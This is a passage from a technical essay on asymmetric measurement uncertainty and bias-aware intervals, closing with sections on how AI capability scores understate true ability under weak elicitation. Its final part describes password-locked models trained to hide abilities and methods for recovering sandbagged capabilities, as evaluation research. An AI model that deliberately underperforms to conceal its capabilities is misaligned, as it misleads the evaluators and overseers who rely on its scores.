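|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method, k = 2 | y − 5.5 to y + 21.4 | 26.9 | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Probabilistically symmetric, 95% | y − 2.6 to y + 23.4 | 26.0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Shortest, 95% | y − 3.7 to y + 21.7 | 25.4 | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| One-sided upper limit, 95% | up to y + 20.5 | none | 0% | 5.0% |

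For a symmetric distribution such as the normal, the shortest and the probabilistically symmetric intervals are the same. For a skewed one, the shortest interval is narrower because it excludes more of the long tail, where probability density is low. In JCGM's example of a skewed distribution, the shortest interval is 1.69 units long and the probabilistically symmetric one is 1.76. The shortest interval leaves 0.6% of the probability below it and 4.4% above.

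A one-sided error lengthens the tail on one side, so the shortest interval is a bad choice for anyone who relies on the limit on that side. In the test-score example, the shortest interval is 0.6 points narrower but raises the miss rate on that side from 2.5% to 3.7%. A one-sided limit is the most direct way to show how high the true score could be, provided the report states its probability. The one-sided 95% limit is y + 20.5, and the one-sided 97.5% limit is y + 23.4.

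### Getting the direction of the tail right

It is easy to simulate readings by mistake instead of true values. Under-elicitation spreads the readings downwards for a fixed true score, so their distribution has its long tail below, whereas the possible true scores for a fixed reading have their long tail above. Decker, Steele and Douglas (2006), in *Harnessing Simulations for GUM-Compliant Evaluation of Uncertainty in Measurement*, compare getting the direction of the tail right to getting the sign of a correction right. If the readings were simulated, they choose the value to report, usually the mean, and reflect the whole distribution about that value.

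If the testers corrected the mean but forgot the reflection, they would report an interval from y − 7.4 to y + 18.6. Its width would be right, but the true score would exceed the upper limit 7.6% of the time, about twice as often as with the usual method, which needs no simulation.

Decker and colleagues also advise comparing the simulated values with the curve they should follow. They drew 20 billion normal values with each of two random-number generators, and the values from the weaker one followed the curve only down to about 1/100,000 of its peak. That point is nearly five standard deviations from the mean, so the flaw would hardly affect a 95% limit.

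### The reported value

After the simulation, the testers could report either the raw score, y, with an uncertainty of +23.4/−2.6 points, or the corrected score, y + 8.0, with an uncertainty of +15.4/−10.6 points. The limits are the same, but only the corrected score is sensible as a single value.

Particle physicists often publish results with unequal upper and lower uncertainties. D'Agostini (2004), in *Asymmetric Uncertainties*, reviews how these arise from curve fitting, nonlinear formulas and systematic effects. He concludes that in all these cases the published value is biased relative to the value that the full information would give. This supports correcting by the mean even when the reported interval is asymmetric.

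Brazzale (2026), in *Asymmetric errors*, finds that there is still no consistent procedure for handling such results, and separates two quantities that people may quote as the uncertainty, the root-mean-square spread and the central 68% region. These are nearly the same in the test-score example, where the standard deviation is 6.7 points and the central 68% region extends 6.7 points above the mean and 6.5 below. A reader who saw only these figures would think the distribution was symmetric and double them to get a 95% interval of +13.5/−13.0 points. The correct interval is +15.4/−10.6 points, so the asymmetry that matters here appears only outside the central 68% region.

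### How far the upper limit depends on the assumed distribution

The half-normal distribution is an assumption, and other one-sided distributions are just as easy to simulate. In the next table, the mean shortfall stays at 8.0 points and the random error at 3 points, and only the distribution of the shortfall changes. An exponential distribution has a longer tail than a half-normal one, so it produces more very large shortfalls.

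| Distribution of the shortfall | Usual interval, k = 2 | True score above the usual interval | Monte Carlo 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, 0 to 16 points | y − 3.0 to y + 19.0 | 1.6% | y − 2.2 to y + 18.2 | y + 16.9 |
| Half-normal | y − 5.5 to y + 21.4 | 4.0% | y − 2.6 to y + 23.4 | y + 20.5 |
| Exponential | y − 9.1 to y + 25.0 | 4.7% | y − 3.1 to y + 30.0 | y + 24.5 |

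The lower Monte Carlo limit moves by less than one point, because the random error largely determines it. The upper limit moves by almost 12 points, from y + 18.2 to y + 30.0, although all three distributions require the same correction. About half of this change comes from the different standard deviations, which the usual method also takes into account, and the rest comes from the shape of the tail, which that method ignores.

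Assuming the wrong distribution for the shortfall can make the upper limit too low. If the shortfall is really exponential but the testers assume a rectangular distribution, the true score exceeds their upper limit 11% of the time instead of 2.5%. If they assume a half-normal distribution, it exceeds the limit 5.7% of the time. Switching from the usual method to Monte Carlo moves the half-normal upper limit by only 2 points, so the choice of distribution matters more than the method of calculation.

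JCGM offers the *principle of maximum entropy*, which selects the distribution that adds the least information to what the laboratory already knows. If the laboratory knows only a lower and an upper limit, the distribution is rectangular. If it knows only the best estimate of a quantity that cannot be negative, the distribution is exponential, with that estimate as its mean. The same principle gives the half-normal distribution if the laboratory knows only the root mean square of the shortfall.

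This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the principle requires an upper limit or a best estimate of the bias. Testers who know only that a score is too low have neither, so they cannot use it to derive a distribution. They have to choose a number themselves, and that number largely determines the result. For example, doubling the half-normal scale from 10 to 20 points raises the upper end of the 95% interval from y + 23.4 to y + 45.3.

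The rectangular distribution needs particular caution because it assigns zero probability to any shortfall beyond its upper limit. When the limits are inexact, JCGM provides a distribution with sloping, slightly curved sides. In its example, a certificate gives a voltage as 10.0 ± 0.1 V, and the 0.1 may have been rounded from anything between 0.05 and 0.15. Allowing for this raises the standard uncertainty by only 4%.

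That formula assumes a fixed midpoint, so it does not suit a shortfall with a known lower limit of zero and an uncertain upper limit. In each trial of the simulation, the testers can first draw the upper limit and then draw the shortfall. If the upper limit of 16 points in the table could be anything from 10 to 22, the upper end of the 95% interval rises from y + 18.2 to y + 19.9.

Whichever distribution is chosen, the 95% coverage refers to the assumed distribution of shortfalls. Whether any coverage guarantee applies to a single fixed shortfall is a separate, disputed question.

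### When a symmetric interval will do

Clause G.5.3 of the Guide accepts a symmetric interval, y ± U, in most cases. If the asymmetry is small, the probability lost on one side roughly equals the probability gained on the other. The clause makes an exception where errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other. It also states that the estimate and u_c alone are not enough to calculate an interval with equal probability above and below its limits.

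In the test-score example, the gain and loss nearly balance, so the usual interval has 95.7% coverage. But the true score exceeds the upper limit 4.0% of the time, so the balance does not help someone who relies on that limit.

The asymmetry matters less when other errors are larger. If the random error had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 3, the true score would exceed the usual upper limit 2.7% of the time, close to the nominal 2.3%. A laboratory can therefore run the simulation once to check whether its usual interval is good enough, as Decker and colleagues also describe.

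A calibration problem in the Guide's collection of worked examples, which JCGM published in July 2026, shows both situations. A microwave power meter reflects a small fraction of the power that reaches it. This fraction is the sum of the squares of two small measured quantities, so it cannot be negative. In the December 2024 draft, JCGM gives each quantity a standard uncertainty of 0.005 and compares the usual method with Monte Carlo. The results below are in millionths of the power and assume independent errors. The usual method includes the correction for nonlinearity.

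| Measured values of the two quantities | Estimated loss | Usual 95% interval | Shortest Monte Carlo 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50 | −48 to 148 | 0 to 150 |
| 0.010 and 0 | 150 | −70 to 370 | 0 to 367 |
| 0.050 and 0 | 2,550 | 1,566 to 3,534 | 1,590 to 3,543 |

In the last row, the loss is large compared with its uncertainty, and the two methods nearly agree. In the first two rows, the usual interval includes impossible negative losses. Cases like the first row are not unusual, because manufacturers try to make both quantities zero. Without the correction for nonlinearity, the usual method would give the meter in that row a loss of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

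JCGM describes the usual upper limit of 148 in the first row as reasonably accurate. It is close to the upper limit of the shortest interval, but that interval starts at zero, so the 5% of probability it excludes lies entirely above it. The possible losses in this row follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 50, for which the probabilistically symmetric interval runs from 1.3 to 184. A laboratory that wants no more than a 2.5% chance of the loss exceeding the upper limit needs the limit of 184. The symmetric interval excludes a loss of zero, which is the most probable value, so it would be a poor choice for judging whether the meter could be perfect.

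## What 95% coverage means when the error is fixed

After a calibration, an instrument still has a small error that the laboratory could not detect. This error usually stays the same between readings, but the Guide's method includes it in u_c in the same way as random scatter. As a result, for a particular instrument, a 95% interval can contain the true value more than 95% of the time or much less.

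### Three meanings of 95%

Willink and White's *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis* uses the example of a factory that sells biscuits in packets labelled 200 g and weighs each packet before shipping it. Suppose the balance's readings scatter with a standard deviation of 1 g. The balance also has a calibration error, which stays fixed until the next calibration. Across many balances of this type, calibration errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1 g. Then u_c is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 g, and the interval with k = 2 is ±2.83 g.

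| Calibration error, in either direction | Coverage | Average number of misses in 1,000 weighings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 99.5% | 5 |
| 1 g | 96.6% | 34 |
| 2 g | 80% | 204 |
| 3 g | 43% | 568 |
| Average over all balances | 95.4% | 46 |

The first four rows give the *conditional coverage*, the success rate over repeated readings with one fixed calibration error. The last row gives the *average coverage*, the success rate over many calibrations or many laboratories. About a quarter of the balances have less than 95.4% coverage. Nearly 5% of the balances are off by 2 g or more, so for about one factory in 20 the interval misses at least a fifth of the time.

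The 95% can also be a *degree of belief* about a single result rather than a success rate. If a packet reads 202 g, someone might be 95% sure that its weight is between 199.2 g and 204.8 g.

Willink and White illustrate the difference with a medical test. A disease affects 1% of people, and the test detects 80% of cases but gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Of 10,000 people, 80 with the disease and 990 without it test positive, so 7.5% of those who test positive are ill. A frequentist, who uses probability only for repeatable events, would apply the 7.5% to a person picked at random from those who tested positive. A Bayesian, who also uses probability for degrees of belief, would tell a particular patient that they have a 7.5% chance of being ill. But if the patient saw the doctor because of symptoms, the probability should be higher, and it is hard to say by how much. Similarly,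 95.4% may be right for balances in general but too high for one that somebody has dropped.

The same distinction applies to one-sided errors. In the previous section's example, the testers' Monte Carlo interval for an AI system's score runs from y − 2.6 to y + 23.4. Averaged over the assumed half-normal distribution of shortfalls, it contains the true score 95% of the time. It almost always contains the true score if the actual shortfall is 10 points, but does so 87% of the time if the shortfall is 20 points and only 30% of the time if it is 25 points.

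### The Guide's answer

In clause E.3.4 of the Guide, JCGM considers the average of n readings that all share a fixed offset. Leaving out a scale factor that the clause also includes, the standard uncertainty is given by

u² = u_offset² + s²/n,

where u_offset is the standard uncertainty of the offset and s is the standard deviation of the readings. If the factory weighs the same packet 1,000 times, the second term almost disappears and the interval for the average is ±2.0 g. This interval contains the packet's weight virtually every time if the calibration error is below 1.9 g, and virtually never if it is above 2.1 g. The 95% therefore depends almost entirely on the calibration error.

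Clause E.3.5 acknowledges that some traditional treatments reject this formula because they reserve probability for events that can occur many times under the same conditions. JCGM considers it equally valid to treat probability as a degree of belief, which it defines by a bet. A rational person's degree of belief in an event is 50% if they would be equally happy to win a small sum if the event happens or if it does not. By extension, a person who is 95% sure that a value lies in an interval would be equally happy to bet on that or on drawing a white ball from a bag with 95 white balls and 5 black ones.

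In Clause E.4.4, JCGM applies this to what some critics call a "truly systematic effect". In its example, a procedure uses a mathematical series whose later terms are not exactly known. This shifts every result by the same unknown amount, which repeating the measurement cannot reveal. JCGM argues that a laboratory with reason to suspect a significant offset can use that knowledge to assign it a distribution, however simple. A strict frequentist would have to leave the effect out of the uncertainty, which could make the interval much too narrow. De Courtenay and Grégis (2017) attribute metrologists' adoption of Bayesian methods to the difficulty of handling systematic errors with frequentist ones, but challenge the view of measurement that came with the change.

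Clause E.4.4 is about unknown offsets, so it does not justify treating a known bias, such as the inspection machine's −4.0 μm, as random.

### Frequentist objections

Willink and White object to assigning probabilities to constants. Before a measurement, a frequentist can say that the procedure has a 95% chance of producing an interval that contains the true value. Once the interval has been calculated, nothing random remains, so the frequentist says only that they are "95% confident" in it. Willink and White judge a statistical method's value to science by its long-run success rate.

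They still include systematic errors in u_c. They interpret INC-1, the 1980 recommendation behind the Guide, to mean that a systematic error is a draw from a population of possible errors. They cite the accompanying report, which lets the experimenter choose the shape of "the underlying population". A frequentist who accepts this obtains the same ±2.83 g for the balance as a Bayesian, but interprets the 95% as average coverage. This does not answer Colclough's question of what population the errors come from. A manufacturer could answer it for balances by testing 100 of them, but the unknown terms of one mathematical series have no comparable population.

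The two approaches can also give different numbers. *Interval estimations in metrology* (2014) describes a simple case, measuring a quantity that has a known sign and is small compared with the uncertainty. Willink had simulated repeated measurements of one such quantity and found that the success rate of Bayesian intervals differed from the stated probability.

The microwave power meter in the previous section is an example. For a perfect meter, which reflects nothing, the Monte Carlo interval that leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side never contains the true value. Willink and White report a similar result for the size of the reflected signal. A Bayesian can defend the 95% as an average over all the values the quantity might have, but that average is misleading if it gives little weight to values near zero, which are common in practice.

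Willink (2024), in *Paradox?*, makes a more theoretical objection. JCGM's 2008 supplement on Monte Carlo methods treats a distribution as expressing what is known about a quantity, but Willink proves generally that information alone cannot determine a distribution. To illustrate the proof, consider two independent sources that each establish only that the side of a square plate is between 1 cm and 2 cm. A laboratory assigns each source a rectangular distribution. Multiplying the two distributions gives a 50% probability that the side is shorter than 1.5 cm. If the laboratory first converts each distribution into one for the plate's area and multiplies those, the probability is 58%. Both calculations use the same information, so the laboratory has no basis for preferring either answer.

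A Bayesian can avoid the contradiction by starting with a *prior*, a distribution for belief before seeing either source, and counting it only once. Multiplying two finished distributions counts the prior twice. Neither source provides a prior, so the laboratory has to choose one. Willink's proof is therefore a good argument against claiming that a distribution follows from the information, but not against presenting it as the laboratory's judgement. Willink agrees that a distribution for a constant can describe subjective belief.

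### A thousand packets on one balance

If the biscuit factory weighs 1,000 different packets on one balance, a frequentist can promise that intervals calculated this way contain the true weight 95.4% of the time across many such balances, while a Bayesian can say they are 95.4% sure of the interval for each packet. Both expect 46 misses, but neither can promise the factory a number close to 46, because all the readings share the same calibration error. Half of the balances would average fewer than 16 misses per 1,000 packets, and 12% would average more than 100.

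Suppose the factory wants a packet that is only just underweight to have at most a 5% chance of passing. Using u_c, it adds a margin of 1.645 × 1.41 = 2.3 g and rejects any packet that reads below 202.3 g. If its balance reads 2 g high, a packet that is only just underweight passes 37% of the time. A regulator who monitors hundreds of factories might be satisfied with an average of 5%, but this factory's customers would get far more underweight packets than if the chance were 5% there too.

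If calibration errors follow the assumed distribution, the factory can get a stronger guarantee by widening the interval. About 95% of balances are off by less than 1.96 g, and a half-width of 1.96 + 1.645 = 3.6 g gives at least 95% coverage on each of them. This interval is 27% wider than ±2.83 g.

### Intervals for a bounded bias

The factory may have no distribution for the calibration error but know a limit, B, that the error never exceeds. It can then calculate an interval with at least 95% coverage for every possible error within that limit. Let u be the standard uncertainty from everything except the bounded error, here 1 g. An interval of ±m·u has coverage

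Φ(m − |δ|/u) − Φ(−m − |δ|/u).

This decreases as |δ| increases, because the interval loses more probability on the exposed side than it gains on the other. *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019) includes a proof. The worst case is therefore |δ| = B, and m has to satisfy

Φ(m − B/u) − Φ(−m − B/u) = 0.95.

m is the 95% quantile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean B/u and standard deviation 1. Since Φ(−x) = 1 − Φ(x), the equation for m is the Ue equation with B/u in place of the estimated bias ratio r, as in Kaplan and Liu's shortened interval. Ue has less than 95% coverage if the bias is larger than estimated, whereas the bounded version has at least 95% coverage for any bias up to B.

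Suppose the balance is never off by more than 2 g. The Guide would treat all errors within this limit as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of 2/√3 = 1.15 g for the calibration error and 1.53 g in total. The table compares the resulting interval with the bounded-bias interval and with the interval from adding B to 1.96u.

| Method | Half-width | Coverage, no calibration error | Coverage, 1 g error | Coverage, 2 g error |
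|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular distribution, k = 2 | 3.06 g | 99.8% | 98.0% | 85% |
| Bounded bias | 3.64 g | 99.97% | 99.6% | 95.0% |
| B + 1.96u | 3.96 g | 99.99% | 99.8% | 97.5% |

The rectangular interval has 96% coverage on average if all errors up to 2 g are equally likely. With the bounded-bias interval, the factory can expect no more than 50 misses in 1,000 weighings on any balance within the limit, however the errors are distributed. Its coverage falls to 74% if the balance is off by 3 g, which is beyond the limit.

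Statisticians and economists call these intervals "bias-aware". In *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, Armstrong and Kolesár (2015) use them to measure a jump in a curve, such as the effect of a scholarship that goes only to students above a certain mark. Fitting straight lines on either side of the cutoff causes a bias if the curve bends. Researchers do not know how much it bends, but they can set an upper limit. Armstrong and Kolesár explain that adding the largest possible bias to the usual interval makes it wider than necessary because the bias "cannot be in both directions at once". Their method in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* often gives a largest bias of half a standard error, for which the multiplier is 2.18 instead of 1.96.

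As with Ue, when the bias is large, the interval is hardly narrower than the one from simple addition. *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data* (2026) describes the sharper method but reports intervals based on simple addition, because the allowance for bias accounts for almost all of their width.

The choice of the limit B matters much more. Armstrong and Kolesár show that, in their setting, researchers who estimate B from the same data cannot guarantee coverage unless they make further assumptions. They advise choosing B beforehand and repeating the calculation for a range of plausible values. *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026) also lists estimating the limit from the same outcomes among the steps that invalidate the guarantee.

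Another approach is to calculate how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. *Bias-aware meta-analysis* (2026) does this for combined results from several studies. For example, an estimate five standard errors from zero stays significant at the 5% level as long as the bias is below about 3.4 standard errors. Readers who disagree about how large the bias could be can compare their own limits with this figure.

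### Bounds with a known sign

If the direction of the error is known, the interval can be shorter. Suppose the balance can only read low, by up to 2 g. In *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, Armstrong and Kolesár recommend shifting an estimate so that its largest possible biases in the two directions are equal. Adding 1 g to the reading y does this, which leaves a bias between −1 g and +1 g. The multiplier for B/u = 1 is 2.65, so the interval runs from y − 1.65 g to y + 3.65 g. It is 5.3 g wide, compared with 7.3 g for the symmetric interval, and still has at least 95% coverage.

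However, the true weight can be above the upper limit up to 5% of the time. Keeping this to no more than 2.5% on each side requires a slightly wider interval, from y − 1.96 g to y + 3.96 g. This is the method from the section on linear addition that lengthens only the side affected by the bias, with B in place of the estimated bias.

A one-sided limit needs a bound on the bias in only one direction. To find a lower limit, Armstrong and Kolesár subtract 1.645 standard errors and the largest amount by which the estimate could be too high. For the biscuits, if the balance reads at most 2 g high, the factory needs a margin of 2 + 1.645 = 3.6 g to keep the chance of passing an underweight packet at 5% or less. That is 1.3 g more than the margin based on u_c, so the factory would have to fill its packets slightly more or reject more of them.

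### The proposal to redefine uncertainty as doubt

In 2025, JCGM considered a new definition of measurement uncertainty for its vocabulary. Under the proposed definition, uncertainty is the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement, and a probability distribution for the measurand describes that doubt completely. *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, a short article supporting the change, traces the wording to a 2015 NIST guide by Antonio Possolo, who was inspired by a 1999 beginner's guide by Stephanie Bell of the NPL.

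The current definition is based on the spread of values. According to a note accompanying it, laboratories sometimes add an uncertainty component for an estimated systematic effect instead of correcting for it.

A frequentist can accept the word "doubt". Willink, in *Measurement Uncertainty and Probability*, also writes that "uncertainty means doubt", but defines standard uncertainty by the typical size of a procedure's errors. The second part of the proposal is harder for a frequentist to accept because it assigns a distribution to a constant. *In pursuit of a fit-for-purpose uncertainty guide* argues that replacing the frequentist treatment of error with a Bayesian treatment of knowledge is misguided. Possolo sees less of a conflict, and agreed in a referee's report (*Truth and Uncertainty at the Crossroads*, 2021) that error and uncertainty are complementary ways of interpreting the same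 doubt.

The new definition would not change the ±2.83 g interval for the balance. Neither definition specifies whether the 95% refers to one balance or to an average over many balances.

Within JCGM, the working group responsible for the Guide proposed the change, but the vocabulary group worried about replacing a mathematical quantity with a non-mathematical one. According to the minutes of JCGM's January 2025 meeting, joint meetings in July and September 2024 had made slow progress, so the committee planned a webinar to find out what other metrologists thought. About 900 people attended the webinar on 2 July 2025. Despite the two-thirds support in the poll, half of the respondents wanted more justification before forming an opinion.

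Some members of the vocabulary group felt that the webinar had not presented all sides evenly, and they published their concerns in the journal *Metrologia*. Another concern was that the word "doubt" could make measurements seem unreliable, particularly in laboratory medicine. In January 2026, JCGM agreed to put the draft with the old definition to a six-month vote. It decided to consider only editorial comments for this edition and keep technical ones for a future revision. If the member organisations approve the draft, the old definition will remain in force for now.

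## How far AI capability scores fall short, and how the shortfall is measured

Earlier examples assumed that an AI system scoring 60% on a benchmark would score 65% "if properly elicited". Proper elicitation could mean an hour of rewriting prompts or a million dollars of further training, and the two would give different true values. The bias of an AI score is therefore undefined until someone specifies the measurand.

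### Defining the measurand

*Capability elicitation* means getting the best performance out of a model after its main training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes it as finding the score someone could probably reach with the effort a motivated bad actor would make. That effort can include better prompts, more computation and *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also relates elicitation to the skills and computing resources of different malicious actors.

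These descriptions suggest a definition. Let B be a stated budget of prompting effort, tools, fine-tuning and computation. The measurand, Y(B), is the highest average score that the model can reach on a set of tasks with any setup that B allows. For testers who use one such setup,

δ = average score with their setup − Y(B) ≤ 0.

The sign of the bias follows from the definition, because no permitted setup can score higher on average than the best permitted setup. The definition uses averages because a single lucky run can score higher than the best setup's average.

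The size of the bias depends on B. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, an illustrative model succeeds at 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and 30% with 50 million. The 5% score may have no bias if B is 2 million tokens, but its bias is −25 percentage points if B is 50 million. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. At the illustration's rate of 5.4 points per doubling, the model would succeed at 35% of tasks with 100 million tokens, and the 5% score would have a bias of −30 points if B were that large.

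Google DeepMind's paper acknowledges that there is no clear limit to how much elicitation to do, because further improvement is always possible. OpenAI set a rough limit for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, by assuming an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

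The bias can change sign when the measurand changes. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written software fixes it studied, all of which had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The benchmark score is therefore too high as a measure of how often a system produces a usable fix without human feedback.

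### Why weak elicitation lowers a score

Most of the tests in this section give the model a *scaffold*, software that lets it use tools, shows it the results and controls when the run ends. A poor setup can lower the score because the model refuses the task, lacks a necessary tool, loses track of its earlier work or runs out of tokens.

Researchers understand the token limit best. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the minimum number of tokens models needed for a task rose with the time it would take a skilled person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one of its simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

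Adding questions to a test does not reduce the shortfall caused by a token limit, because the same limit applies to every question. About 8% of the cybersecurity tasks in AISI's work with Irregular were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, testers would miss about 8 solvable tasks in a test of 100, and about 80 in a test of 1,000.

### Retests with a different scaffold

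The largest measured gap from a change of scaffold comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team behind Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested every model with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. In December 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, it compared those scores with results from Claude Code, a scaffold made by Anthropic, the developer of the models:

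| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 points |

According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks. If the two runs were independent, the change in Opus 4.5's score would have a standard uncertainty of about 10 points. Its improvement is therefore much too large to be due to chance, but the decline for Opus 4.1 could be.

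Unlike on CORE-Bench, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no clear advantage on METR's tasks. METR measures a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. In METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct, a simple loop of acting and observing, in only 50.7% of statistical resamplings of the results. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the estimate. GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's own scaffold in 14.5% of resamplings. The contrast with CORE-Bench may come from the tasks, or from ReAct being a better starting point than CORE-Agent, since a measured gap depends on both the weaker and the stronger setup.

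*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and planned three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst when attempts affected by a software fault were excluded. Counting those attempts as failures reduced the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

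The gap between the highest and lowest of three scores overstates the real difference on average, because it can never be negative. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, chance alone produces an average gap of 5 points. The 6-point gap for GPT-5.5 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

Other comparisons found small or moderate effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, although one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. Starace cites a larger difference from an earlier result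 on the same benchmark, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

AISI's 2025 protocol cites older research finding that elicitation can improve a model as much as multiplying its training computation by five to twenty. This figure cannot be used to correct a benchmark score because it is not in percentage points.

### Retests with a larger computing budget

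McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They kept the scaffold fixed and raised the token budget beyond what published evaluations typically use. Each model attempted every task five times while being told whether its answers were correct, and five times without being told. The table gives the gain averaged over both conditions, followed by its spread between models.

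| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 points |
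| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 points |

The two software gains are small partly because the starting budgets were already large. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, the typical budget is tiny, yet a larger one added almost nothing.

Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam depends on feedback that a real user might not have. The gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they were not. McFadyen and colleagues also credited a model with its best answer even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rates on most benchmarks. If B does not include a way to recognise the right answer, the scores from these retests can exceed Y(B).

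The effect on time horizons is larger. AISI estimates the longest cybersecurity task that the leading models complete 80% of the time at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

### Retests after fine-tuning

OpenAI's retest of gpt-oss combined fine-tuning with web browsing and other tools. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned version scored above human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the biology gains partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater ability. Having several copies of the model vote on the answer did not improve results.

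According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The original score of zero could not have supported that conclusion because it measured the model's willingness to answer.

### Retesting as a reference method

A retest with a stronger setup resembles a chemist's comparison of a routine method with a reference method. This comparison with laboratory practice is an inference, since the AI studies above do not make it. The important difference is that a chemist's reference method is supposed to be nearly unbiased, whereas the stronger AI setup may also give a score that is too low. If the retest is g points higher than the original score, and still falls short of Y(B) by h points, the total shortfall is

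|δ| = g + h, with h ≥ 0.

The studies measure g. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. In a separate evaluation, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected further gains with more tokens. So h was probably above zero for a larger B.

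A retest score can also be too high. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that elicitation can overfit, meaning that testers tune the setup to the particular questions in the test. Testers can reduce this risk by using one set of questions to choose the setup and another to score the model.

The measured shortfall sometimes includes the effect of an unrelated error. After the CORE-Bench team corrected its grading and removed an impossible task, the score of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. Attributing the whole gap between 95% and the original 42% to under-elicitation would count the effect of the grading errors along with that of the weak scaffold. Chemists face the same problem when an apparent recovery reflects both extraction losses and an instrument error.

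### Password-locked models as spiked samples

AI researchers can imitate a spiked sample, with its known added amount, by using a *password-locked model*, which they train to perform well only when a password appears in the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained such models to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing. They then tried to restore the hidden ability without using the password. Because they knew the score with the password, they knew how much there was to recover:

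recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

For example, a model that scores 30% when locked, 80% with the password and 75% after elicitation has a recovery of 90%. The parallel with spiking is again an inference and is not made by Greenblatt and colleagues.

Fine-tuning on good examples brought the researchers' models close to the score they reached with the password in programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but left them well short of it when the task was to explain errors in computer code. Fine-tuning on examples from a weaker model also recovered less, however many examples the researchers used. When they had no good examples and could only reward correct answers, the result depended on how often the locked model already succeeded.

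Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, report recoveries for a newer method:

| Models | Share of the hidden ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Eleven models that they locked themselves | 94–101% |
| Three locked models released by other researchers | 99%, 94% and 44% |
| Five models instructed in the prompt to answer wrongly | 24–100% |

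The method failed on models with a different kind of lock. Even the good results help little with an ordinary model, because nobody knows what share of the gap elicitation recovers in that model. A 10-point rise in score from elicitation would imply a full gap of 10.6 points if elicitation recovered 94% of it, but 22.7 points if it recovered 44%.

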